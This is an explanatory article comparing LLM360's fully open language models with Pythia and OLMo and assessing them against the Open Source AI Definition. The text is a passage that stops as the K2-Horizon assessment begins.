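# LLM360 among fully open language models: Pythia, OLMo and the Open Source AI Definition

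## What does LLM360 release, and what does it mean by fully open?

LLM360 is an initiative that publishes large language models together with the data, code and records from their development. Three organisations started it in December 2023: Petuum, a company that builds language models; Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi; and Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) now runs it. The latest release, K2-Horizon, is a family of six models that came out in September 2026, the largest with 375 billion parameters. IFM calls these models "fully open", while many developers call a model open when they have published much less.

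### What training leaves behind

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training repeatedly gives the model text, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

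IFM's technical report on its newest models, *K2-Horizon* (2026), divides this work into three stages. Pre-training, which uses most of the computing power, has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts and increases the length of document the model can handle at once. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on demonstrations of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

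Along with a better set of weights, each stage produces the training text in the order the model saw it, the code that cleaned the text and ran the training, and configuration files with settings such as the learning rate. It also produces logs of the loss and the state of the hardware. Because a run lasts weeks or months and machines fail, developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called an intermediate checkpoint, so that they can restart from it.

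Most developers who release anything release only the final weights. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune such an open-weight model, but outsiders can't check whether its training text included benchmark questions. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and enough records for an outsider to study or repeat the training.

### The framework of December 2023

The founding paper, *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), opens by criticizing partial releases. It compares fourteen earlier models on seven kinds of disclosure, from training code to the order of the data. Developers disclosed less as models improved. Those behind older releases such as GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and Pythia provided all seven kinds, while those behind Llama 2 and Qwen, from the summer of 2023, provided only the configuration, and those behind Mistral and Yi provided none.

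Liu and colleagues thought this was harmful because users could not look for the sources of a model's biases or for leaked test questions, and research teams had to rediscover, at great expense, what others already knew. They also thought even a fairly generous disclosure could be insufficient. Meta described the mixture of data behind its first LLaMA model but did not release the processing code, and models trained on an open imitation of that data did not match LLaMA's scores.

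Their remedy is a list of things to publish:

- the pre-training data, with the details of filtering, processing and training order;
- the full training code, with hyperparameters and system configuration;
- every intermediate checkpoint saved during training, with the optimizer states where there are any (these are running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights);
- the metrics: training logs, hardware statistics and evaluation results.

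Knowing the order of the data lets researchers work out which text a model had seen by a given checkpoint. For Amber, the first model in the series, the team shuffled the whole corpus, split it into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after each.

Liu and colleagues used this to study memorisation, which matters both for privacy and for the quality of a model. They took 1,000 sequences from each chunk, gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and let it write the next 32. The score is the share of tokens it got right:

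$$\text{memorisation score}=\frac{\text{number of positions } j \text{ from 33 to 64 at which } g_j=t_j}{32}$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ of the true training text and $g_j$ is the token the model generated there, so the score ranges from 0, when no token matches, to 1, when all of them do. Amber reproduced more than 1% of the sequences perfectly. Checkpoints memorized the last chunk they were trained on much better than earlier chunks. The score for a given chunk dipped slightly as training went on, then rose again. Nobody could have observed this dip with only the final weights and unordered training text.

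Checkpoints also let researchers test a new data mixture without training a large model from scratch, which most laboratories can't afford. They can start from a checkpoint halfway through training and raise the share of, say, Wikipedia from there. Someone building a medical or legal model can also start from an intermediate checkpoint instead of fine-tuning the finished model.

The LLM360 team copied LLaMA's architecture exactly and its training settings as closely as it could, but Amber averaged 45.2 on four standard benchmarks, against 49.7 for LLaMA-7B. Liu and colleagues point to the lack of an exact description of LLaMA's training data. That is plausible, but problems in Amber's own training run may also have contributed. The team skipped four chunks of data that made the loss calculation break down, and it saved the early checkpoints at too low a numerical precision.

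The team also forgot to save Amber's optimizer states. The paper's comparison table gives Amber a tick for them and its conclusion lists them among the released artifacts, but according to the section on problems, the team never kept them. Anyone who resumes Amber's training has to restart the optimizer from scratch, as the team did after every interruption. Disclosing the omission serves the project's aim of openness, but the discrepancy also shows that ticks in openness tables are worth checking.

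### From Amber to K2 Think V2

Amber has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.26 trillion tokens, mostly English text with some code. CrystalCoder, a companion model of the same size, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of English and code and was released with 143 checkpoints. Cerebras (2023) announced the launch with its partners and called itself LLM360's first hardware partner. CrystalCoder was trained on a supercomputer that Cerebras had built with the Abu Dhabi company G42. The *Amber* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, an outside catalogue, rates the model's training data as well documented and openly available.

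The next model, K2-65B (also known as K2 Diamond), was about ten times larger, with 65 billion parameters, and was again trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with 140 checkpoints, the exact sequence of training data divided to match them, the logs, and browsable galleries of the model's answers at different points in training. The loss spiked twice during training. Each time, the team let the damaged run continue for a few steps before going back to an earlier checkpoint. They published the checkpoints from those steps too, so that others could study what goes wrong.

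The team saved and numbered 360 checkpoints from the first stage of training but uploaded only 120 of them, because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes. It released the code and weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. The dataset is under the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which covers rights in the collection but doesn't settle who owns the texts inside it.

By then LLM360 was moving into MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). MBZUAI had announced the institute before LLM360 appeared, according to Middle East AI News' *New framework for open-source LLMs*, and formally launched it on 22 May 2025, with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley. In the launch announcement, MBZUAI (2025) presented LLM360 and K2 as the institute's own work. People moved too, including Hector Liu, who in 2023 was head of engineering at Petuum and led MBZUAI's language-model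 team, and who now directs the Silicon Valley laboratory. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models and data, the old LLM360 account holds only a notice that everything has moved to IFM.

IFM's first reasoning model, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), departed from the LLM360 pattern. It was built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so IFM did only the post-training. The team fine-tuned Qwen on a public collection of worked reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. It released the weights and code. An outsider could repeat much of IFM's work but would still not know what text Qwen was pretrained on.

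In one of the team's own experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to the Qwen base model improved results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by nearly 40%. Applied after fine-tuning, it added only 5%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning. Without Alibaba's data, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 40% came from mathematics that Qwen had already absorbed in pre-training. K2-Think was an open-weight model with an open post-training recipe, but it was not fully open in LLM360's own sense.

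IFM itself made a version of this argument three months later. Its report on its next base model, *K2-V2* (2025), attributes the widely varying effects of reinforcement learning across papers to differences in undisclosed pre-training data. IFM trained the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens and published a dataset for each training stage: TxT360 for pre-training, TxT360-Midas for mid-training and TxT360-3efforts for fine-tuning.

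The model card for LLM360's *K2-V2* links to checkpoints from pre-training and from each of four mid-training stages. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 41.1 after the second mid-training stage and 94.7 after the third. To investigate why, a researcher can load the checkpoints from before and after the third stage and read the mid-training data.

Even K2-V2 was trained partly on the output of a model whose own training data is unpublished. IFM used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to generate roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers for K2-V2's pre-training. Readers can inspect this text, but they cannot trace the patterns that K2-V2 may have picked up from Mistral's model through it.

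In January 2026 IFM rebuilt its reasoning model on this base. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes the result as open from pre-training through post-training, using only data that IFM had curated. Some of the added science questions came from Nemotron, a collection by the chipmaker Nvidia. The rebuild still closed the gap in openness left by the first K2-Think's base model.

### K2-Horizon, promised and delivered

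K2-Horizon extends the approach from one base model to six models and all their training stages. The table below uses IFM's figures from *K2-Horizon*. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the table calls the parameters used "active".

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Checkpoints | Logged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
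| 0.9B | 0.9B | 5.0T | 36 | 11 |
| 3.7B | 3.7B | 22T | 68 | 11 |
| 7B | 7B | 22T | 70 | 14 |
| 32B | 32B | 22T | 69 | 7 |
| 36B-A4B | 4B | 22T | 69 | 7 |
| 375B-A23B | 23B | 15.1T | 68 | 8 |

In total, there are 380 checkpoints and 58 training runs with public logs, and IFM also provides 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The four models in the middle of the table shared one corpus and one recipe, and they include two pairs whose members saw identical batches of text. These pairs allow a cleaner comparison than most public models do. If the two models in a pair behave differently, the pre-training data cannot be the reason, and a researcher can look to size or design instead.

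Not all of the material was available at first. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. The German journalist Patrick Cornelißen (2026) checked the next day and reported in *K2 Horizon* that the weights were available under Apache 2.0, but that IFM wrote on the flagship model's page that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". Two datasets linked from the model pages, one for pre-training and one for mid-training, returned an access-denied error, and neither appeared in IFM's public list of datasets.

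IFM's pages support this. The model cards for a compressed version of the flagship, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, and for the sparse mid-sized model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, contain the same future-tense sentence. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, the 32B model first appeared as an unfinished checkpoint, with the final one still to come. IFM described the checkpoints, data and code as already public only for the 7B model, in IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*. Cornelißen thought IFM had announced more than it had yet delivered, but he did not consider this deception. He advised anyone who wanted K2-Horizon for its reproducibility to check before relying on it.

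By November IFM listed everything as public and linked to each item. The pre-training data had become five datasets under new names. TxT360-v2 holds web text, and the other four cover mathematics, code, instruction-following and general behaviours such as planning. TxT360-v2 is under a Creative Commons attribution licence, and the others are under Apache 2.0. IFM seems to have put up at least one of the pages before adding the data, since an early copy of the *SFT-Reasoning* page has a description but no data files that the site's viewer could detect. Anyone can now view the rows of the largest of the five, Pretrain-Behaviors (8.4 terabytes), in a browser and stream its files without downloading the whole dataset.

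The list has no successor to the mid-training dataset from the September links. The five datasets account for all 21.6 terabytes of the headline figure, so it covers only pre-training. For the later stages, *K2-Horizon* offers the programs that selected, annotated and generated the data instead of datasets, and states that users can regenerate the data with them.

The pipelines are valuable because developers seldom publish them, and a team that wants similar data for its own model may prefer the pipeline to the finished dataset. They are less useful for finding out what K2-Horizon itself learned from. Its mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, and regenerating that much text is expensive. Where a pipeline samples its text from a language model, a second run will also tend to produce different text from the first. The memorisation study on Amber needed the exact sequences the model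 had seen, and researchers would not have those for K2-Horizon's mid- and post-training.

The order of K2-Horizon's training data is also less certain. IFM's list of artifacts groups the datasets by subject and has no entry for the exact training sequence, which the K2-65B release supplied chunk by chunk. A researcher may be able to reconstruct the order from the code and the published mixture, but that takes more work than reading it from a file. K2-Horizon is by far LLM360's largest release, with more checkpoints and code than any predecessor, but K2-V2 is more complete in its mid-training and fine-tuning data.

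## How do LLM360's releases compare with Pythia, OLMo and other fully open models?

Fully open language models existed before LLM360. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released GPT-J in May 2021, and the comparison table in LLM360's founding paper gives it every tick that Amber has. Liu and colleagues name Pythia, a later EleutherAI project, as the closest to their own. The other main rival is OLMo, a series that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, began in 2024.

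### Pythia's controlled design

EleutherAI built Pythia for experiments and treated high scores as secondary. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, a large English corpus, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. It trained every model on about 300 billion tokens and gave the eight models in each set the same batches in the same order.

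The Pythia team saved the untrained weights, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ten more within the first 512 steps, for a total of 154 per model. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so at step 50,000 the smallest and largest models have both trained on the same 105 billion tokens. A script rebuilds the exact batch for any step. To keep the steps aligned, the team used batches four to eight times larger than usual for its smaller models, and found that they still trained normally.

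Biderman and colleagues used this control to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect how strongly a model ties occupations to a gender. For each of four model sizes, they loaded a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the run on otherwise identical batches. On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model matches to an occupation, each retrained model gave the stereotyped answer less often than the original, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model came to prefer the anti-stereotyped answer. Only the pronouns had changed, so the difference must come from them. Comparing models trained on different corpora could not have isolated this effect, because the corpora would differ in many other ways. Scores on a second bias test also improved but were noisy, and the team could not tell whether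 the noise came from the models or the test.

Pythia's known data order also let the team ask whether a model memorises late text better than early text. As in the later Amber study, the model had to continue a sequence from its first 32 tokens, but only an exact match of the next 32 counted as memorised. If position in training makes no difference, memorised sequences should turn up at a constant random rate, and the number $n$ in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution:

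$$P(n)=\frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of memorised sequences per batch. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fit this very closely. A developer therefore can't protect private text just by placing it early in training.

This seems to conflict with the Amber study, in which checkpoints had memorised their most recent chunk much better than older ones. Both results could still hold, because an Amber chunk is about 3.5 billion tokens, roughly 1% of a Pythia run, and an effect confined to the last 1% would hardly change a fit over the whole corpus. The Amber study also gave credit for partly correct continuations. Both projects published their checkpoints and data, so other researchers can test this explanation.

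### What LLM360 set out to add

Liu and colleagues call Pythia pioneering but argue that it had fallen behind current practice. By late 2023, developers were training on trillions of tokens, and some trained models on language and code in separate stages. LLM360 offered a release standard that new models could continue to meet. Liu and colleagues also point out that Amber, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on public benchmarks.

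Much of that advantage probably came from more training. A common estimate of training compute, which Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, use to compare models, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this estimate Amber took about $5.1\times10^{22}$ operations and the largest Pythia about $2.2\times10^{22}$.

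Amber also lacked Pythia's main strength, a set of models that researchers could compare to isolate the effect of scale. Amber came in one size, and its companion CrystalCoder was trained on different data, so comparing those two would not isolate that effect. LLM360's contribution in 2023 was a more up-to-date training run, documented as fully as Pythia's, and a commitment to keep producing such runs.

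### OLMo from 2024 to Olmicro

Ai2 released the first OLMo in early 2024 and an improved version that April, with better data and twice the context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). OLMo 2 followed in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Walsh and colleagues trained the largest on 6.6 trillion tokens and published the data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints. They also described what had made training unstable and how they fixed it. For post-training they used Tülu 3, a recipe Ai2 first developed on Meta's open-weight Llama models.

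Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the release a "model flow", meaning that it includes every stage, checkpoint and dataset on the way to the final model. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix called Dolma 3. Mid-training added 100 billion, and a third stage on long documents added 50 or 100 billion. Ai2 published the exact tokens the models trained on and the larger pools it drew them from, including 9 trillion tokens for pre-training. It also made small samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for researchers with little computing power.

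The post-training data, called Dolci, is also public, with separate sets for fine-tuning, for learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and for reinforcement learning. One branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which avoids the problem K2-Think had with Qwen's undisclosed data. Ettinger and colleagues note that when test questions have leaked into mid-training data, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers. For RL-Zero, they removed practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training text.

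In April 2025, Ai2 also released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of training tokens in real time for passages that match a model's answer. A match shows that the wording appeared in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer.

In December 2025 Ai2 updated the 32-billion-parameter models. According to *Olmo 3*, the team ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which added more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of how well models follow precise instructions. The result, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is the strongest large Olmo with a full record.

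In March 2026, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the cost of open research at extreme scale was "extraordinary" and that a non-profit had to ask whether donations were best spent on keeping pace. He said work on OLMo would continue. Microsoft then hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior researcher on every Olmo paper since OLMo 2, GeekWire reported. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on post-training for Olmo, also left Ai2.

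The work still had funding. A $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia brought a new computing cluster online in May, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists new architectures and larger pre-training runs among the Olmo team's plans. One new architecture, Olmo Hybrid, came out in March. Some of its attention layers, which compare each token with all earlier ones, are replaced by recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the earlier text. Ai2 says that in some cases this matched earlier models with about half the training data.

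While IFM has moved up to 375 billion parameters, the newest release, from Ai2, is for researchers with modest hardware. On 30 November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro* presented five hybrid models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters as a successor to Pythia. Pythia's largest model performs at about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one eight-chip machine, so a university group could repeat the whole run.

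### Where each release leads

The table compares the two K2 releases with Pythia and the two most relevant Olmo releases. Token counts are for pre-training of the largest model, and compute is estimated with the formula above, using only active parameters for K2-Horizon.

| Release | Largest model | Tokens | Compute | Checkpoints | Training data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 12B | 0.3T | $2.2\times10^{22}$ | 154 for each of 16 models | All, from its single stage |
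| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32B | 5.5T | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | All intermediate checkpoints | Pre-, mid- and post-training |
| Olmicro (2026) | 2.7B | 5.1T | $8.2\times10^{22}$ | 1,707 across five models | All three base-training stages |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70B | 12T | $5.0\times10^{24}$ | Pre-training and four mid-training stages | Pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 375B (23B active) | 15.1T | $2.1\times10^{24}$ | 380 across six models | Pre-training; programs for later stages |

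Among modern models, Olmo 3 has the most complete data release. A researcher who finds an unusual behavior in Olmo 3 Think can search for its source in the pre-training text, the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement-learning problems. With K2-Horizon, they could search only the pre-training text and would have to regenerate the rest. K2-V2, which is twice the size of Olmo 3, has a data release that is nearly as complete.

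K2-Horizon leads in scale and in the variety of its models, from one small enough for a phone to one that needs a server with several chips. It also includes an unusually full account of how IFM made its synthetic data. IFM published the synthetic pre-training text, about 10 trillion tokens, along with the programs that generated it.

The projects differ less in their logs and licences. Like IFM, Ai2 published logs for Olmo 3's base models and post-training. It did the same for Olmicro and also published logs of shorter experiments with Olmicro's architecture. EleutherAI released Pythia's models under Apache 2.0, as IFM did with K2-Horizon's, and Ai2 used the same licence for OLMo 2 wherever it could.

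Pythia remains useful despite its age. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models learn language during training, used 27 Pythia checkpoints alongside others from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The 42 checkpoints from Olmo 3 covered all three stages of base training. Researchers can't use Pythia to study mid-training, because its training had no such stage.

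### Pythia's control and K2-Horizon's shared corpus

K2-Horizon allows the kind of comparison that Amber lacked, because it includes four models trained on the same corpus, and two pairs of them also share batches. The corpus is more than seventy times larger than the data used in a Pythia run, so findings from these models are more likely than Pythia's to hold for the models people now use.

IFM used a published method to scale the training settings with model size, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the loss curves of all four models nearly coincide once normalised. If that holds more widely, a developer can compare a large run with a small one that has already finished, and notice early if the large run is going wrong.

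Pythia is more useful for studying scale, though, because it covers a far wider range of model sizes. Its largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as its smallest, whereas the dense K2-Horizon models trained on the shared corpus differ by a factor of less than nine. Pythia also has eight sizes, and a trend across them is much better evidence than a difference between two models.

Pythia's checkpoints are also closer together. Each of the four K2-Horizon models has about 70 checkpoints, including some from stages after pre-training, so the pre-training checkpoints are on average more than 300 billion tokens apart, which is as long as Pythia's entire training. That is probably too far apart to show when a small model learns grammar.

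K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter mixture of experts uses about one-seventh as many parameters per token as its 32-billion-parameter dense model and, by IFM's account, comes within a few points of it on every benchmark. Besides being sparse, the mixture has fewer and narrower layers, and a new attention mechanism that the dense model lacks. So although the two models share training data, comparing them doesn't reveal which of these design choices accounts for a difference in behaviour.

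Olmicro is less strictly controlled than Pythia, though Ai2 compares the two. Its five models follow one recipe, but the smallest was pre-trained on 423 billion tokens and the largest on 5.07 trillion, so the finished models differ in both size and amount of training data. Pythia is therefore still better for studying the effect of size alone. Olmicro suits forecasting, since developers usually increase size and data together. A line fitted to its four smaller models predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points.

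### First, largest, strongest

LLM360 was not the first fully open project, and its founding paper doesn't claim that it was. It also didn't produce the first fully open reasoning model, since IFM's K2 Think V2 appeared two months after Olmo 3 Think.

The claim to be largest is stronger. K2-Horizon's flagship has more than twice as many parameters as BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model from 2022 that Liu and colleagues credited with full disclosure. But BLOOM uses all its parameters for every token, while the flagship uses only 23 billion of its own. Measured by pre-training compute, the flagship isn't the largest model in its own family. The dense 32-billion-parameter model took about twice as many operations, and K2-V2 took more than either.

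In December 2025 Ettinger and colleagues called Olmo 3.1 Think 32B the strongest fully open thinking model. It beat K2-V2's 70-billion-parameter instruction model on eleven of the fifteen benchmarks where they had scores for both. Olmo scored higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.3), while K2-V2 scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (64.0 against 57.5). Ai2 ran this comparison on its own test suite, but the result still reflects well on its training recipe because K2-V2 had more than twice the parameters and over four times the training compute.

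The other fully open models scored lower. Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 70.2 on MMLU in the same tests, against 88.4 for K2-V2 and 86.4 for Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues also report that Olmo 3's base models outperform Marin, a fully open model from Stanford. Scores are closer among small models. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, averaged 56.7 on Ai2's base-model tests and Olmicro's largest model averaged 56.5, although SmolLM3 was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

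K2-Horizon was released after those comparisons, and its flagship is more than ten times the size of Olmo 3.1. The flagship is very likely the strongest fully open model for work with tools and code, since IFM reports results in those areas that rival those of much larger open-weight models. The opening comparison in IFM's report sets the flagship against open-weight competitors and leaves out Olmo.

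### The distance to the best open-weight models

Before K2-Horizon, fully open models competed mainly at middle sizes. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B roughly matched Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B in mathematics after training on about one-sixth as much text. It scored lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (83.3 against 90.2), and almost ten points lower on GPQA, but was much better at following precise instructions.

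Lambert was more critical when he left Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he described Olmo's performance as "far from the frontier", even among models of similar size. He added that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further back, as other laboratories moved quickly on new methods for training agents.

K2-Horizon is a partial answer to this. IFM compared the K2-Horizon flagship with four open-weight models from around the same time: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. It is smaller than most of them, yet it ranks first or second on most of the tests of coding and of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It leads all four on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, with 65.3, and on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about large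 codebases, with 48.4. On Toolathlon-Verified it also beats GPT-5.6 Terra, a proprietary OpenAI model.

The gap is wider in expert science. *K2-Horizon* names Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and CritPt, a test of research-level physics, as the flagship's main weaknesses. This pattern fits the flagship's training, which included agent tasks from the start of mid-training. IFM then used reinforcement learning to train separate versions for search, knowledge work, tool use, science and instruction following, and merged their weights. Four of those five areas are close to what the agentic tests measure.

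These comparisons come from the developer, which chose the tests to feature. They still suggest that a fully open model can now perform comparably to the leading open-weight models on agentic tasks, which Olmo could not do in mid-2026. IFM has only partly addressed Lambert's complaint about recipes, because other teams can now train agents with its code and task generators but still lack its finished post-training data.

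## Does LLM360 meet the Open Source AI Definition?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for deciding whether a software licence is open source. In October 2024 its board approved a counterpart for AI, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). OSAID is pass or fail, although LLM360, Pythia and OLMo can be ranked by how much they release. In a trial that OSI ran in 2024, LLM360 reviewed its own models Amber and CrystalCoder, and both qualified. K2-Horizon is newer than the trial and harder to judge, because IFM published programs instead of data for the later stages of its training.

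### What the definition requires

Version 1.0 starts from four freedoms that the Open Source Initiative took from the free software movement. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can't do this without the right materials, which OSI calls the "preferred form" for making modifications. For ordinary software that is the source code. For a machine-learning system it has three parts:

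- Data Information, which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete code for processing the data, training the model and running it, under an OSI-approved licence;
- the parameters, under terms that OSI approves.

Data Information must include a full description of the training data, covering its origin, selection, labelling and filtering. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

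OSI mentions intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states only as examples of what a developer might include with the parameters. LLM360's framework calls for both, and for the data, so it is stricter than OSAID. LLM360 failed to save optimizer states for Amber, but that would not prevent Amber from meeting OSAID.

OSI applies the same requirements to anything called "open source weights", so an open-weight model with undisclosed training data fails even if its weights have a permissive licence. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 3 June 2024, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, settled during the drafting that a model built on such a model also fails. The first K2-Think therefore fails, because IFM built it on Alibaba's Qwen.

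Developers may train on any kind of data, but they have different duties depending on its legal status. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes:

| Class of data | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Give full details of where to get it |
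| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Give full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer has an explainable reason not to pass it on, such as patients' privacy | Describe it closely enough for others to build a dataset with the same structure |

Version 1.0 itself requires only descriptions and lists, but OSI's answers add a duty to share open data and count "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) likewise gives the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information when a developer can't distribute that data. OSI's explanations are therefore stricter than the text its board approved. The difference matters little for Amber but a great deal for K2-Horizon.

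### The 2024 validation

In early 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked four working groups to examine BLOOM, OpenCV, Llama 2 and Pythia, and to vote on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Training code and parameters came out as required, and training datasets only as "maybe required". OSI put the cut-off just above the datasets, a choice it describes as arbitrary. It then tested whether Pythia would still pass, and Llama, Grok and Phi still fail, if datasets were optional.

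Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, using drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition. OSI reported these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder, Google's T5 |
| Would pass with different licence terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The drafts sorted the systems as OSI had hoped, but this is weak evidence that the drafts were right, because OSI chose the cut-off with those outcomes in mind. The records are also patchy. StarCoder2 has a verdict but is not on the list of 13 reviewed systems, and three systems on the list (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no verdict. Most volunteers couldn't find enough documentation to finish their reviews. OSI acknowledges in its *osi townhall 10* slides (2024) that much of the analysis was incomplete.

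BLOOM shows how much weight the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives to licence terms. Its developers disclosed more about its training than Meta did about Llama 2's, but their licence forbids certain harmful uses. Danish Contractor, who worked on BLOOM's governance, objected that the draft definition would make BLOOM look worse than less transparent models such as Mistral's, and so discourage openness. Pam Chestek replied that open source also means unrestricted rights, which matter as much as transparency. The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 27 May 2024 summarises the exchange.

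The final text keeps Chestek's position. Zacchiroli (2024), a computer scientist who helped review Llama 2, explained to Debian's developers that a term breaching any point of the Open Source Definition disqualifies the whole system. A system therefore fails if its terms ban dangerous uses, even if the developer adopts the ban purely for safety and publishes everything else.

### How LLM360 passed

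The only reviewer for LLM360 was Victor Miller, who worked there, and OSI's report describes LLM360 as "self-certified". Two Google employees reviewed OLMo, and Pythia had one reviewer from Samsung and three from EleutherAI. Mer Joyce, who ran the process for OSI, told a volunteer that each system needed at least one unaffiliated reviewer, according to the discussion under *Initial Report on Definition Validation*. The report notes that LLM360 had put itself forward.

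Self-review had a practical advantage because LLM360's staff knew where the documents were. Outside review did not guarantee a firm answer, since OLMo's reviewers did not feel equipped to decide whether licences on anything other than software complied with OSI's rules. For Mixtral, OSI relied on information from another openness list to conclude that Mistral had not released its data-processing code under an approved licence. An outside reviewer might still catch an error like the mistaken tick for Amber's optimizer states in LLM360's founding paper.

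The Open Source Initiative cautions that the results are a learning exercise and "not certifications of any kind". It will keep approving legal documents but will not review individual AI systems. The drafts were also looser than the final text. Draft 0.0.8 classed training datasets as optional and did not yet require a list of where to obtain public and third-party data. Amber should meet the final text too, since LLM360 published the training data itself and the European Open Source AI Index independently found that data open and well documented.

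Miller submitted five models, listed in *Draft v0.0.8 Review from LLM360*: Amber, CrystalCoder and three fine-tuned versions of them. OSI's results include only Amber and CrystalCoder. Miller also commented that the draft reflected open source principles as they apply to AI. He asked how OSI would treat the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which LLM360 used for K2-65B's data. He thought the license was compatible with OSI's principles, but it is written only for data, and the draft applied a software standard to data. OSI's summary of his comments includes no request to make releasing training data or checkpoints mandatory, although LLM360 requires itself to release both.

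LLM360 then endorsed the finished definition. In the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations*, Hector Liu calls the definition "a meaningful, reasonable, and holistic standard" that fits LLM360's mission of community-owned AI. EleutherAI also endorsed the definition. Percy Liang of Stanford was glad that OSI required the complete data-processing code, which he considers the main driver of model quality, but he wanted to see how developers applied the definition to real models.

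### K2-Horizon under the definition

OSI does not rule on individual systems, including K2-Horizon, so the following assessment has no official standing.

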